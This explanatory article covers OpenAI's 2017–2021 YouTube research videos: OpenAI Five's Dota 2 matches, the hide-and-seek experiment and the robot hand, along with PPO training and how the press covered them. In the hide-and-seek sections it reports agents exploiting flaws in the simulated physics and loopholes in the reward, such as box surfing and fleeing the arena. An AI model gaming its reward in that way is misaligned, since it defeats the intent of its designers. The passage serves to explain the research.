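# OpenAI's YouTube research videos, 2017–2021: OpenAI Five, hide-and-seek and the Rubik's Cube robot hand

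## The channel, its audience and the methods behind its videos

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, now best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a research laboratory and had no commercial product until June 2020, when it announced a paid service that gave software developers access to its language models. Before then, it used its YouTube channel to show its research to the public, often in research explainers, which are short videos that present a result to a general audience, usually alongside a blog post and a paper. Three of them became well known. *OpenAI Five* (June 2018) introduced a team of five programs that played the video game Dota 2 against people. *Multi-Agent Hide and Seek* (September 2019) showed simulated figures playing hide-and-seek, and *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (October 2019) showed a physical robot hand in a laboratory.

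Journalists disagreed about what sort of organisation OpenAI was. VentureBeat's *OpenAI teaches a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's cube* described it as a San Francisco research firm that Elon Musk had co-founded, with backing from Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and the investor Sam Altman. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube* called it a "for-profit AI research lab", while the entertainment site Nerdist, in *AI Learns to Play Hide-and-Seek, Shows Path to ‘Intelligent Agents’*, called it a "multi-billion-dollar non-profit". The confusion was understandable because OpenAI started as a non-profit, then in March 2019 set up a company under the non-profit's control that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return.

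OpenAI released its hide-and-seek and Rubik's Cube results in 2019, each with a paper, a blog post and a video. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) submitted the hide-and-seek paper, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, to a public repository on 17 September, and the video and blog post appeared the same month. OpenAI's blog post *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) is dated 15 October, and Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) submitted the paper of the same name a day later. In *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, Liang and Kurenkov set out to separate the project's progress from its publicity, and called the accompanying video "slickly produced".

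### What OpenAI uploaded

The channel joined YouTube on 9 March 2017, according to *OpenAI YouTube Channel Stats* (2025) by vidIQ, which sells tools to YouTube creators. The earliest upload listed by Plushcap, another tracking site, is from May 2017. Neither date fits a start in 2016.

Plushcap's catalogue is a third-party snapshot whose latest entries are from September 2024, and it may lack videos that OpenAI removed before Plushcap compiled it. It lists 90 videos up to the end of March 2024, the same number that Growbotics AI's *YouTube Channels* (2024), a directory of AI and robotics channels, recorded on 31 March. The match is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI may have deleted other videos before that date.

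Up to October 2019 there are 39 videos. Their titles sort roughly as follows:

| Kind of video | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Short explainers and research clips | 13 | *Robots that Learn*, *OpenAI Five*, *Multi-Agent Hide and Seek* |
| Dota 2 matches, gameplay and event recordings | 14 | *Dendi vs. OpenAI at The International 2017*, the six parts of *OpenAI Five Finals* |
| Further footage of the robot hand | 3 | *Learning Dexterity: Uncut*, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand: Uncut* |
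| Talks, workshops and symposia | 9 | Summer interns' talks from 2018, *OpenAI Robotics Symposium 2019* |

Dota 2 accounts for 16 of the 39 videos, counting two explainers as well as the match recordings. The few uncut robot videos matter as evidence because they show the pauses and fumbles, whereas an edited explainer can join the best seconds of many attempts. OpenAI published one of its robot hand turning a block in 2018 and one of the hand with the Rubik's Cube in 2019. OpenAI still chose which attempts to upload, so even an uncut video cannot show how often the hand failed.

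The explainers stop in October 2019, and the catalogue has nothing more until July 2020. The next 23 videos are all from the demo days of OpenAI Scholars, a programme that paid newcomers to machine learning to study the field and finish a project. OpenAI uploaded twelve in July 2020, including five from the 2018 demo day, and eleven in May 2021. The catalogue has no video about GPT-3, the language model that made OpenAI's move into commercial products possible, or about its paid service, although OpenAI launched both during this period.

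OpenAI returned to showing its own work in August 2021 with seven demonstrations of Codex, a model that writes computer code and that developers could apply to use. The videos had titles such as *Creating a Space Game with OpenAI Codex*. OpenAI continued to explain its research in *Aligning AI systems with human intent*, released in February 2022, and *DALL·E 2 Explained*, a video about an image generator released that April. From March 2023, product launches dominated the channel, along with conference talks and, later, customer stories from companies such as Moderna. In May 2024, OpenAI uploaded 23 videos about one model, GPT-4o, more than it had uploaded on all subjects in any whole year from 2017 to 2019.

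### How many people watched

On 25 June 2025 the channel had about 1.57 million subscribers and 74.7 million total views, according to vidIQ. Plushcap's *OpenAI YouTube Trends* lists 2.09 million subscribers in October 2026, up from 1.41 million in January 2025. YouTube rounds subscriber counts to three significant figures, according to Tubefilter's *Top 100 Most Subscribed U.S. YouTube Channels • April 2025* (2025), so these counts are accurate to about ten thousand.

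These figures are not a reliable guide to the channel's audience in 2019. Growbotics AI recorded 31.6 million views for the whole channel at the end of March 2024, and the total more than doubled in the next fifteen months. Another tracker, SocialPruf's *OpenAI (@openai) Youtube Stats & Analytics* (2026), counted 123 million views over the twelve months to June 2026, well above the channel's entire total a year before. Five short clips about Codex account for about 91 million of those views. The clips had about 2,300 likes in total, or one for every 39,000 views, while *Introducing GPT-5* had one for every 42. Paid advertising would produce as few likes per view as the Codex clips had, but SocialPruf does not record how viewers reached them.

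View totals can also go down. vidIQ recorded a loss of 792,204 views for the channel on 23 June 2025. A deleted or hidden video or a correction by YouTube could explain the drop.

The 2024 figure gives only an upper limit for the 39 videos of the research years. Its 31.6 million views also include the launch of GPT-4, the first film about the video generator Sora and everything else on the channel, and the views of the 39 videos had built up over as long as seven years. Their audience at the time of release was therefore smaller, probably much smaller.

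It is unknown how much smaller the videos' early audience was, because no dated view counts have surfaced for *OpenAI Five*, *Multi-Agent Hide and Seek* or *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. Plushcap's catalogue has no view counts, and SocialPruf's list of top videos covers only recent uploads. Today's counts can't show the size of the early audience because they combine viewers from 2018 and 2019 with those who came after ChatGPT made OpenAI famous.

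Many people also saw the results on other channels. The largest clearly documented retelling is by Two Minute Papers, where Károly Zsolnai-Fehér summarises new research. The channel had 425,000 subscribers in December 2019, according to Synced's *2019 in Review* (2019), a list of ten recommended AI channels. In *OpenAI Plays Hide and Seek…and Breaks The Game!*, Zsolnai-Fehér explains the hide-and-seek result in a little over five minutes, with chapter titles such as "They learned what?!". Smith (2020) included the video in *AI videos we've been watching this year*, a selection for the website AIhub at the end of 2020. People who remember "the hide-and-seek video" may well be thinking of this one. Its views don't count towards OpenAI's total, and no dated view count has surfaced for it either.

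Press coverage is the better evidence that the work reached people beyond researchers. *Hide_and_seek* (Baker, 2019), a note on the lead author's website, lists articles in the *Financial Times*, Vox, *New Scientist* and five other outlets. Nerdist shared OpenAI's own clip, which it had found through the link-sharing site Digg. The BBC covered the robot hand for children in *The robot that can solve a Rubik's cube*. The material also kept reaching new viewers. Hackaday's *Hide and Seek AI Shows Emergent Tool Use* (2021) presented the game as a recent development in January 2021, sixteen months after its release. When one reader complained that the news was old, another replied that they had not seen it before. None of this shows how many people watched the videos.

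### Learning by trial and error

In all three cases, these viewers saw the behaviour of a neural network, which is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes numbers as input, such as the positions of players on a map or the angles of a robot's joints, and produces other numbers as output. Training changes the parameters little by little until the outputs are useful.

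In reinforcement learning the outputs are actions, and the training signal is a numerical reward. The network that turns what a system observes into its next action is its policy. At each step the policy receives an observation and produces an action, the surrounding world changes, and a reward arrives, which may be zero or negative. The aim is to make the sum of future rewards as large as possible on average, with later rewards counting for a little less:

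r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. The policy starts with more or less random actions and is given no examples of correct play. Training makes the actions that led to higher totals more likely.

A program that learns to play against others needs opponents, but humans play slowly and are soon too weak or too strong. In self-play, the program plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve at the same pace. One of the channel's early videos, *Competitive Self-Play* (October 2017), covered this method. In the related RoboSumo project, OpenAI trained simulated wrestlers, which at first could not walk, to move and to push each other out of a ring. OpenAI Five and hide-and-seek both used self-play. The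 robot hand had no opponent, so the increasing difficulty of its training had to come from another source.

All this takes an enormous amount of practice, so the training happened in simulation, a software model of the world. *Ready or Not*, an item in the newsletter of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, puts the hide-and-seek training at 480 million rounds. At one minute per round, a single game running day and night would take more than 900 years. Computers can run thousands of games at once and faster than real time. The newsletter also notes that a physical robot would wear out before completing that much practice.

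Dota 2 and hide-and-seek exist only as software, so their agents never had to work outside simulation. The robot hand's policy had to work on a physical machine whose friction, weight and delays no simulator reproduces exactly, a step known as sim-to-real transfer. By OpenAI's account, a policy solved the Rubik's Cube in simulation in July 2017, but a year later the physical hand could only manipulate a block.

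### PPO and Rapid

The three projects shared training software. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that it trained the hand with the same reinforcement learning code as OpenAI Five. Packt Hub, a publisher's technology news site, reported that hide-and-seek used the training algorithm Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and ran on Rapid, the general-purpose system OpenAI had also used to train OpenAI Five.

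PPO, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, uses two networks. The policy network gives a probability for each possible action, and the critic predicts how much discounted reward is still to come. An action's advantage, A, is the difference between the rewards that followed it and the critic's prediction. It is positive if things went better than predicted and negative if they went worse. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

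The danger is overreaction. One lucky round can push the policy so far that it loses skills it had already acquired, and then its next rounds, from which it must learn, are bad too. PPO limits the size of each change. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO adjusts the parameters to maximise the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

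where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits and ε is a small number, commonly 0.2. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.10 and turned out well. Raising it to 0.12 improves the score, but raising it further improves nothing, so the update has no reason to go beyond that until fresh rounds come in.

Rapid ran the rounds of training on two groups of machines. One group ran many copies of the simulation with the current policy and recorded what happened. The second, which had the graphics processors that neural networks need, pooled the records, computed the PPO update and sent the new parameters back to the first. This loop does not depend on whether the simulation is of Dota 2, hide-and-seek or a robot hand. For each project, the researchers had to supply the simulated world, the form of the observations and actions, and the reward.

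The reward needs the most care, because the algorithm raises whatever number it is given, including in ways nobody intended. Packt Hub gives an example from hide-and-seek, where hiders scored by staying out of the seekers' sight. Without a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders sometimes learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly. Training could take account of the boundary only through the reward. If a hider earns one point for each moment out of sight, a hundred moments behind a wall and a hundred moments running outside the play area both earn a hundred points. With a penalty of ten points for each moment outside, running away scores minus nine hundred, and PPO makes it less likely with every update.

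## OpenAI Five: matches against people

Dota 2 is a video game that the American company Valve released in 2013. Two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Before the game, each player chooses one hero to control. Each hero has its own spells, and there were 117 to choose from in 2019. Heroes earn gold by killing enemies, including the weak computer-controlled "creeps" that march towards each base, and spend it on items that make them stronger. The team that destroys the main building in the enemy's base wins, usually after about 45 minutes. A team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, so it has to guess what its opponents are doing elsewhere. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's paper on the project, puts the prize money at that year's world championship, The International,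 at more than $35 million.

### Observations, actions and training

OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers at a time through the game's programming interface, instead of looking at a screen as a human player does. The numbers included the position, health and speed of up to 189 heroes, creeps and other units, and the time left before each spell was ready again. The game runs at 30 frames a second and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so it made about 20,000 decisions in a game, compared with about 80 moves in a chess game. Each decision combined an action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell, with a target, which could be a unit or a point on a nine-by-nine grid.

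Five copies of one neural network, with about 159 million parameters, controlled the five heroes. Each copy received almost the same numbers as input, plus a marker for the hero it controlled. Hand-written rules bought items, set the order in which heroes improved their spells, and steered the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes. Berner and colleagues thought the network could eventually do these jobs better, but saw no reason to hand them over once the system was playing at a superhuman level.

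OpenAI trained the network with PPO on its Rapid system. Rewarding only wins would have given the network feedback only once in 20,000 decisions, so the team also rewarded things that good players value. Each hero earned 5 points for a win, 6 for a destroyed enemy barracks and 0.006 for each unit of gold, and lost 1 point for dying. The training code subtracted the other team's average reward so that the two sides could not both gain from the same exchange.

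Dividing the reward among five heroes was harder. If each hero keeps only what it earns, it has no reason to make sacrifices for the team. If all five share everything, a hero is rewarded for whatever it happened to be doing when a teammate played well. OpenAI used a number τ (tau), which it called team spirit, to move from one arrangement to the other. With ρ for a hero's own reward and ρ̄ for the team's average, the hero received

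(1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

If one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn none, the average is 2. The final run began with τ at 0.3, which would give the successful hero 7.6 points and each teammate 0.6, and ended with τ at 1, which would give all five heroes 2 points.

The discount factor γ had to be unusually close to 1. OpenAI measured how far ahead rewards still mattered by dividing the time between decisions, 0.133 seconds, by 1 − γ. A γ of 0.99 gives 13 seconds. The final run reached 14 minutes, which requires a γ of about 0.9998. The existing algorithm was enough for planning over such long periods when it ran on a very large number of machines. Researchers, including those at OpenAI, had generally believed that this would need new algorithms, according to OpenAI's blog post *OpenAI Five* (2018).

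The current network played itself in four games out of five and an older version in the rest, so that it would not forget how to beat strategies it had abandoned. The version that met the world champions had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 over ten months, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI Five defeats Dota 2 world champions* (2019). Valve kept updating the game during those months and OpenAI kept adding features, so the team developed ways to transfer a trained network to a changed game, which it called surgery. The team later trained a second network from scratch in the finished set-up. After two months and about a fifth of the computing, the new network beat the old one in more than 98% of games, so much of the original computing had evidently gone into finding out what to build.

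### One against one: Dendi, August 2017

OpenAI's first public match, with one hero on each side, took place on 11 August 2017 on the main stage of The International. Its bot beat Dendi, a Ukrainian former world champion, 2–0. Dendi forfeited the second game after the bot's first kill, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI's Dota 2 Bot Defeats World's Best Pro Player*.

OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced a bot that beat the world's top professionals one-on-one "under standard tournament rules". The claim was accurate, and the bot had also beaten two of the best active players, Arteezy and Sumail, that week. But the contest was narrow, with both sides playing Shadow Fiend, a hero who depends on exact timing. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* pointed out that the bot could play no other kind of game.

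Visitors to the tournament then found ways to beat the bot, which Sumail had called unbeatable. They played more than 1,000 games against it, using any strategy they liked, and OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes three strategies that worked. In one, the player kept luring creeps into a chase around the map until the bot's tower fell.

### Five against five: from the Benchmark to OG

In the blog post that accompanied the video *OpenAI Five* in June 2018, OpenAI reported wins over amateur teams and a good start against semi-professionals. It warned that the system might fail against top players and acknowledged that its restrictions made the game "very different" from the professional one. At that stage both sides had to use the same five heroes, and the game left out two central parts of professional play: wards, which reveal hidden areas of the map, and Roshan, a powerful monster.

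OpenAI lifted these restrictions for the Benchmark, a public match in San Francisco on 5 August 2018. The rules allowed 18 heroes and gave every hero its own invulnerable courier, where the normal game gave each team one courier that could die. The opponents were five players from the top 0.05%, four of whom had played professionally. OpenAI Five won the first two games in 22 and 25 minutes. For the third, the audience deliberately chose a bad combination of heroes for the bots. The network's estimate of its chance of winning was 2.9% at the start, and it lost after 36 minutes.

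The third game is weak evidence about skill, but both it and the first game show how much depends on the choice of heroes. In the first game, the network's predicted chance of winning was 95% after hero selection, although human observers thought the two line-ups were about equal.

OpenAI (2018) reported 100,000 concurrent livestream viewers. GosuGamers' *Bots decimate Humans in the OpenAI exhibition match* put the number at over 70,000, perhaps counted at a different moment. Both figures were reported around the time of the match, unlike the YouTube totals.

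Berner and colleagues list the main matches from the Benchmark onwards, including private ones:

| Date | Opponent | Setting | Couriers per team | Games won–lost by OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | Public | Five | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | Private | Five | 1–2 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | Public | One | 0–1 |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese star players | Public | One | 0–1 |
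| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | Private | One | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | Private | One | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | Private | One | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | Public | One | 2–0 |

OpenAI Five lost two matches at The International 2018 in late August. A third party supplied the line-ups, and OpenAI had started training with a single courier only six days earlier. Engadget's *AI isn't good enough to beat the best 'Dota 2' players* (2018) warned against comparing these games with the Benchmark because the rules kept changing. OpenAI wrote in *The International 2018* (2018) that it did not believe the courier change caused the losses and that the system needed more training. The private match against Team Secret supports this view, because that top professional team had already beaten the bots twice under the old courier rule.

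In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the team that had won The International where the bots lost, in games of 38 and 21 minutes. The games used a pool of 17 heroes and excluded items and spells that create extra units to control. OpenAI attributed the improvement to eight times as much training. It reported that the new version won 99.9% of games against the version that had played at The International, though both played on the latest update of the game, which favoured the newer version.

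In their earlier defeats, the bots had played worse as long games went on. The match against OG did not show whether they still had this weakness, because OG never took them into a long game from a strong position, as the pseudonymous writer gwern noted in an online discussion.

### The Arena

Two wins in two games is weak evidence of how often OpenAI Five would beat OG, since a team with an even chance in each game wins both a quarter of the time. OG also had little opportunity to study OpenAI Five and look for weaknesses.

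From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play OpenAI Five online in an event called the Arena. The system played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total. Berner and colleagues counted a game as a win for OpenAI Five if the human team left early, and 3,140 of its 7,215 wins came that way, some of them straight after hero selection. Without those games, the win rate is still 99.0%.

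Most of these teams were presumably much weaker than OG, so the percentage doesn't show how the system would do over a long series against champions. The Arena instead tested whether anyone could find a weakness in the system. Professionals mostly practise what works against other professionals, while thousands of strangers will try almost anything, and only one of them needs to succeed. Finding a weakness was also worthwhile because OpenAI had switched learning off, so a trick that worked on Thursday would still work on Sunday.

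OpenAI set up the Arena to learn whether people could beat the system reliably, and it appears that a very small number could. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reported that the first human win came after about 459 games, and that two teams later had winning streaks of between three and ten games. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because the average team won about 0.6% of its games, and at that rate three wins in a row would happen about once in five million attempts. These teams may simply have been very good, but WIN.gg's explanation was that they had worked out the best strategy.

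### "World champions" and "basically cheating"

OpenAI headlined its post about the OG match "OpenAI Five defeats Dota 2 world champions." The headline is accurate, but it omits that the match used a reduced version of the game. The post mentions the 17-hero limit well down the page, in a passage about training.

OpenAI also presented the match as public education. Its announcement called Dota 2 a great avenue for "helping people experience modern AI". According to the text of his speech, *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*, co-founder and chief technology officer Greg Brockman told the audience that the event was about "something bigger than who wins or loses". He wanted people to connect with the "strange, exotic, yet tangible intelligences" that AI was producing. The Arena probably did more for this aim than the match, since 39,356 people took part.

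Brockman also called the system's style of play "truly creative". The description has some merit. OpenAI Five gave gold early on to supporting heroes, whom human teams usually keep poor, and professionals had copied the earlier one-on-one bot. But OpenAI's staff had decided which achievements earned points, and hand-written rules determined what the system bought.

The limit of 17 heroes out of 117 is the more serious objection to the headline. In the discussion of the OG match, one participant called the result a "somewhat hollow victory". Another pointed out that the usual answer to a team that attacks in a group, as the bots did, is to send fast heroes round it to take undefended buildings, and that the pool had no heroes suited to this. A third doubted that professionals would ever practise a 17-hero game that no tournament used.

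OpenAI replied that adding more heroes would mainly require more training. Berner and colleagues found that early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. They acknowledged that the gap might grow later in training, and OpenAI's experience suggests that it does. Before the OG match, the team spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. The system's play with the new heroes reached roughly the level of the top 5% of players, but did not reach professional level in time.

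Hero selection would also have needed a new method. OpenAI Five chose its heroes with the help of a stored prediction for every possible pair of line-ups. The number of pairs rises from about 4.9 million with 17 heroes to about 22 quadrillion with 117. OpenAI never showed that OpenAI Five could play the full game, but these obstacles don't prove that it was out of reach.

The phrase "basically cheating" comes from Matthew Gault's article for Motherboard, Vice's technology site, written after the Benchmark. An excerpt survives in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Beating Humans At 'Dota 2' Because It's Basically Cheating*. Gault argued that the bots won because of tight restrictions and "an inhuman advantage", which included direct access to the game's data.

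OpenAI answered that the bots got no information that the rules hid from people. Brockman told The Register, in *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018), that human players could also follow the whole visible map, using a small overview map and shortcut keys. OpenAI added that it wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and that producing screen images for every training game would have taken many times more computing. In June 2018 the bots' average reaction time was 80 milliseconds, which OpenAI admitted was faster than a person's. After complaints about speed, it raised this to 200 before the Benchmark. The final version averaged 217, compared with about 250 for people in laboratory tests.

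The reply deals better with the question of hidden information than with the question of attention. A person has to click on an opponent to see what it is carrying and may miss a fight on the other side of the map, while all five bots received everything at every step. OpenAI said the bots' strength lay in teamwork rather than reflexes, but a complete, shared view should help teamwork most. Berner and colleagues wrote that they did not believe the difference biased the comparison much, but they could not measure its effect because they had no version that played from the screen. Their list of changes to the system includes the entry "remove 'cheating' observations", dated 18 August 2018. The date suggests that the Benchmark version, at least, had received some data it should not have had.

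### Computing power and a later challenge

OpenAI's main lesson from the project was about scale. In its post on the OG match, the company wrote that the team had expected to need sophisticated new ideas, but that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale".

In 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit, Elon Musk telephoned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to ask for more discounted computing for the Dota project, according to a court document quoted in PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*. Nadella agreed, and sent his congratulations after the win over Dendi. In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing, and agreed with Musk that summer on a for-profit company. That realisation came before the win over Dendi, so the win can't have started the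 search for money, though it may have strengthened the case. OpenAI published this timeline during its dispute with Musk and had an interest in showing that he had favoured the change, as Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk’s emails* explains.

Musk later proposed a match that would meet the objection about data. On 25 November 2025 he challenged the best human team at League of Legends, a rival game of the same type, to play Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, during 2026. *TLoL* (2025), a page about a project to build League of Legends programs, quotes his conditions, which let the model see the game only through a camera pointed at the monitor and react and click no faster than a person. The South Korean team T1, the reigning world champions, accepted within a day. Sheep Esports found that most people involved in the game expected T1 to win under those limits, and T1's best-known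 player, Faker, agreed in Outlook Respawn's *Faker confident that T1 can beat Musk's Grok 5 AI*. No report of a result has appeared.

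## Hide-and-seek: an experiment in simulation

OpenAI designed the game in *Multi-Agent Hide and Seek* itself. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, it wanted to see whether competition would drive simulated players to find and use tools. OpenAI rewarded these players only for hiding and finding, whereas it had rewarded its Dota 2 agents for gold, kills and destroyed buildings.

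### The rules and the reward

One to three blue hiders play against one to three red seekers in a square arena. The layout of rooms and walls changes randomly from round to round, and boxes and ramps are scattered around. According to Packt Hub, agents can drag these objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Each agent sees within a 135-degree cone in front of it and senses the distance to nearby objects and walls. Unlike the Dota heroes, each agent acts on its own view and memory.

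A round lasts 240 steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena. Nobody scores during this period. At each remaining step, every hider gets +1 if no seeker can see any hider, and −1 otherwise. The seekers get the opposite. Agents also lose points for going too far outside the play area, and there are no other rewards.

Suppose two hiders run behind a wall, and a seeker finds one of them after 50 scored steps and keeps it in view for the remaining 94. Each hider ends the round with 50 − 94 = −44 points and each seeker with +44. In another round, the hiders spend the preparation phase pushing boxes into the doorways of a room and locking them. They earn no points for doing this, but the seekers never see into the room, so each hider ends with +144.

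Hiders who stood behind a wall and happened to stay out of sight would also get a reward of 144. Blocking the doorways works more often, so PPO, the training algorithm, makes the box-pushing more likely, even though hiders aren't rewarded directly for moving boxes.

### Six strategies

Baker and colleagues identified six strategies, listed below in the order they appeared. The round counts are cumulative and approximate, and the last count is from Quanta Magazine.

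| Rounds played | Team | New strategy | Effect on the other team |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Running away and chasing | Each side has to move with a purpose |
| 25 million | Hiders | Building a shelter from boxes and walls and locking it | Chasing no longer works |
| 100 million | Seekers | Moving a ramp to the shelter and climbing in | Walls no longer protect the hiders |
| 110 million | Hiders | Dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there | Seekers cannot bring a ramp to the shelter |
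| 380 million | Seekers | Climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter | Locking the ramps is not enough |
| 458 million | Hiders | Locking all the boxes before building the shelter | Seekers have nothing to ride |

Hide-and-seek produces an autocurriculum, a series of ever harder tasks that arises because competing agents keep adapting to one another. OpenAI did not have to write these tasks or put them in order. Seekers gain from using ramps only after hiders build walls, and once seekers climb the ramps, hiders have a reason to lock them.

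Baker told Benson, in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, that the training took five days, with about 4,000 games running at once. At that rate, nearly 500 million games would average under four seconds each.

The first four strategies did not surprise the researchers, who then suspected that training would produce no new ones. But 270 million rounds later, the seekers began what the team called box surfing. Agents move by applying a force to themselves, which stands in for walking, and the simulation lets them do this even when they are not touching the floor. An agent on top of a box can therefore grab the box and move it. A person standing on a crate couldn't do this, because they would have nothing outside the crate to push against.

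Agents also found flaws in the simulated physics beyond those used in the six strategies. Hiders removed ramps from the game by pushing them through the outer walls at certain angles. Seekers learned that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle would launch them into the air.

### Tests of the claim

The agents' progress also depended on the scale of training. OpenAI varied the batch size, the amount of recorded play used in each update of the network. With batches of 8,000 or 16,000 samples, the agents never reached the fourth strategy, ramp locking, in the rounds allowed. Above 32,000, larger batches cut training time a lot but the number of rounds only a little. Larger networks needed fewer rounds. According to VentureBeat, the standard version took 132.3 million rounds and 34 hours to reach ramp locking. That is about 20 million more rounds than the table gives, so the table's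 figures are only a rough guide.

When Baker and colleagues repeated the training in less varied arenas, fewer of the six strategies appeared. But Hackaday noted that behaviours took much longer to develop in a changeable world than in a fixed one.

OpenAI also compared competition with curiosity, or "intrinsic motivation", in which an agent has no opponent and earns rewards for exploring. OpenAI used a version that counts how often the agent has been in each situation and gives larger rewards for rare ones. In a common form of this method, the reward for the nth visit is 1/√n, so the first visit earns 1 point and the hundredth earns 0.1.

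The outcome depended on how a situation was defined. When it was defined only by the positions of the boxes, agents moved boxes around without apparent purpose. When it included everything that the hide-and-seek agents observed, they did even less with the objects, presumably because walking about was enough to produce new situations. OpenAI concluded that competition was the more promising way to get "human-relevant skills".

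That conclusion rests largely on people watching the agents and judging which behaviour made more sense. The comparison also favours hide-and-seek, because a shelter helps an agent that earns points for hiding but not one that earns points for novelty.

The transfer tests were a more demanding check. The researchers took agents trained in hide-and-seek, gave them five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, and measured how well they learned. They compared them with agents first trained on curiosity and with agents that started from nothing. VentureBeat reported these results:

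| Task | What the agent had to do | Did hide-and-seek training help? |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and Return | Lock a box and go back to where it started | Slightly |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it had to discover | Slightly |
| Construction from Blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly |
| Object Counting | Keep track of objects it could no longer see | No |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter of boxes around a cylinder | No |

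The last result fits poorly with OpenAI's claim, because agents that had built shelters over hundreds of millions of rounds had no advantage when they had to build one around something else. OpenAI acknowledged that the agents could not use the skill in other contexts after a small amount of new training, and suggested that they had learned skills in an "entangled" form that was hard to adapt. Baker and colleagues thought that even the gains came from better representations of the objects rather than from reusing skills.

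### What OpenAI measured and what it projected

OpenAI wrote in its blog post that adaptation between competing agents "may one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behavior". The paper went further, suggesting that richer environments could let agents acquire "an unbounded number of human-relevant skills". At that point, the researchers had measured six strategies in one kind of arena and obtained uneven transfer results.

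The sequence also ended with the sixth strategy. Two years earlier, OpenAI had written in *Learning to cooperate, compete, and communicate* that in multi-agent environments "there’s always pressure to get smarter". The seekers were still under pressure, but they could not unlock what the hiders had locked. A TechCrunch article reprinted as the World Economic Forum's *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools and break the rules* (2019) called this "the end of the line". OpenAI's projection assumes that a richer world would keep the sequence going. The tests in less varied arenas give this some support, since more variety produced more strategies, but they can't show that the number has no limit.

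"Emergent" here means only that OpenAI neither programmed the behaviour nor rewarded it specifically. Its programmers did supply the boxes, the ramps, the ability to grab and lock objects, and a preparation phase in which building was safe. "Tool use" means that agents moved objects in ways that changed what they or their opponents could reach or see, not that they made tools. Danny Lange of the games company Unity, who was impressed by the work, asked Quanta Magazine whether such systems would ever invent a ladder.

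The video made it easy to read more into the behaviour. The programmers had given the agents big heads, wide smiles and bright eyes, partly to make them easier to observe and partly to suit the playful subject. The faces played no part in the training. The video's story of move and countermove was accurate, but its few minutes give little sense of the 270 million rounds between ramp locking and box surfing.

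Baker was more modest when talking to Quanta Magazine, calling the agents "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient". Baker's colleague Igor Mordatch said the behaviour looked humanlike but that it was unclear whether the agents organised knowledge as people do.

Outside researchers also had doubts. Wojciech Jaśkowski of the Swiss company Nnaisense saw "no groundbreaking methods" in the work, given what AI had already done in Dota and StarCraft. Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked whether such work aimed to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to give them the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, as animals can. Judging by the transfer tests, hide-and-seek had mostly fitted its agents to one niche.

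### Cheating bots and shocked researchers

No rule prohibited riding boxes, although Engadget's headline *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* and the World Economic Forum's "break the rules" both imply that the agents broke one. The agents had only the simulation and the reward to go by, and box surfing was possible in the simulation and increased their reward. OpenAI had itself encouraged the rule-breaking interpretation by writing in its launch tweet, which The Sociable reproduced, that the agents ended up using tools "to break our simulated physics". It would be more accurate to say that the agents used the simulated physics, which differed from real physics.

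The headline of KDnuggets' *OpenAI Tried to Train AI Agents to Play Hide-And-Seek* (2019) also said that the researchers "were shocked by what they learned". Baker said that box surfing surprised the team, but the researchers had predicted that hiders would build forts. The article mostly follows the paper, though it claims that the behaviours learned through competition performed better "in almost all cases" than those learned through curiosity. They did so in three of the five transfer tests. VentureBeat's coverage was fairer because it reported the weak results along with the good ones.

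Some errors were simpler. The subheading of Benson's article says the training took "4,000 games over five days", mistaking the number of games running at once for the total. Engadget reported that hiders responded to the ramps by taking them inside their fort. The hiders did this in a simpler arena, but Engadget gave a round count for it from the main experiment.

### An example of a flawed task

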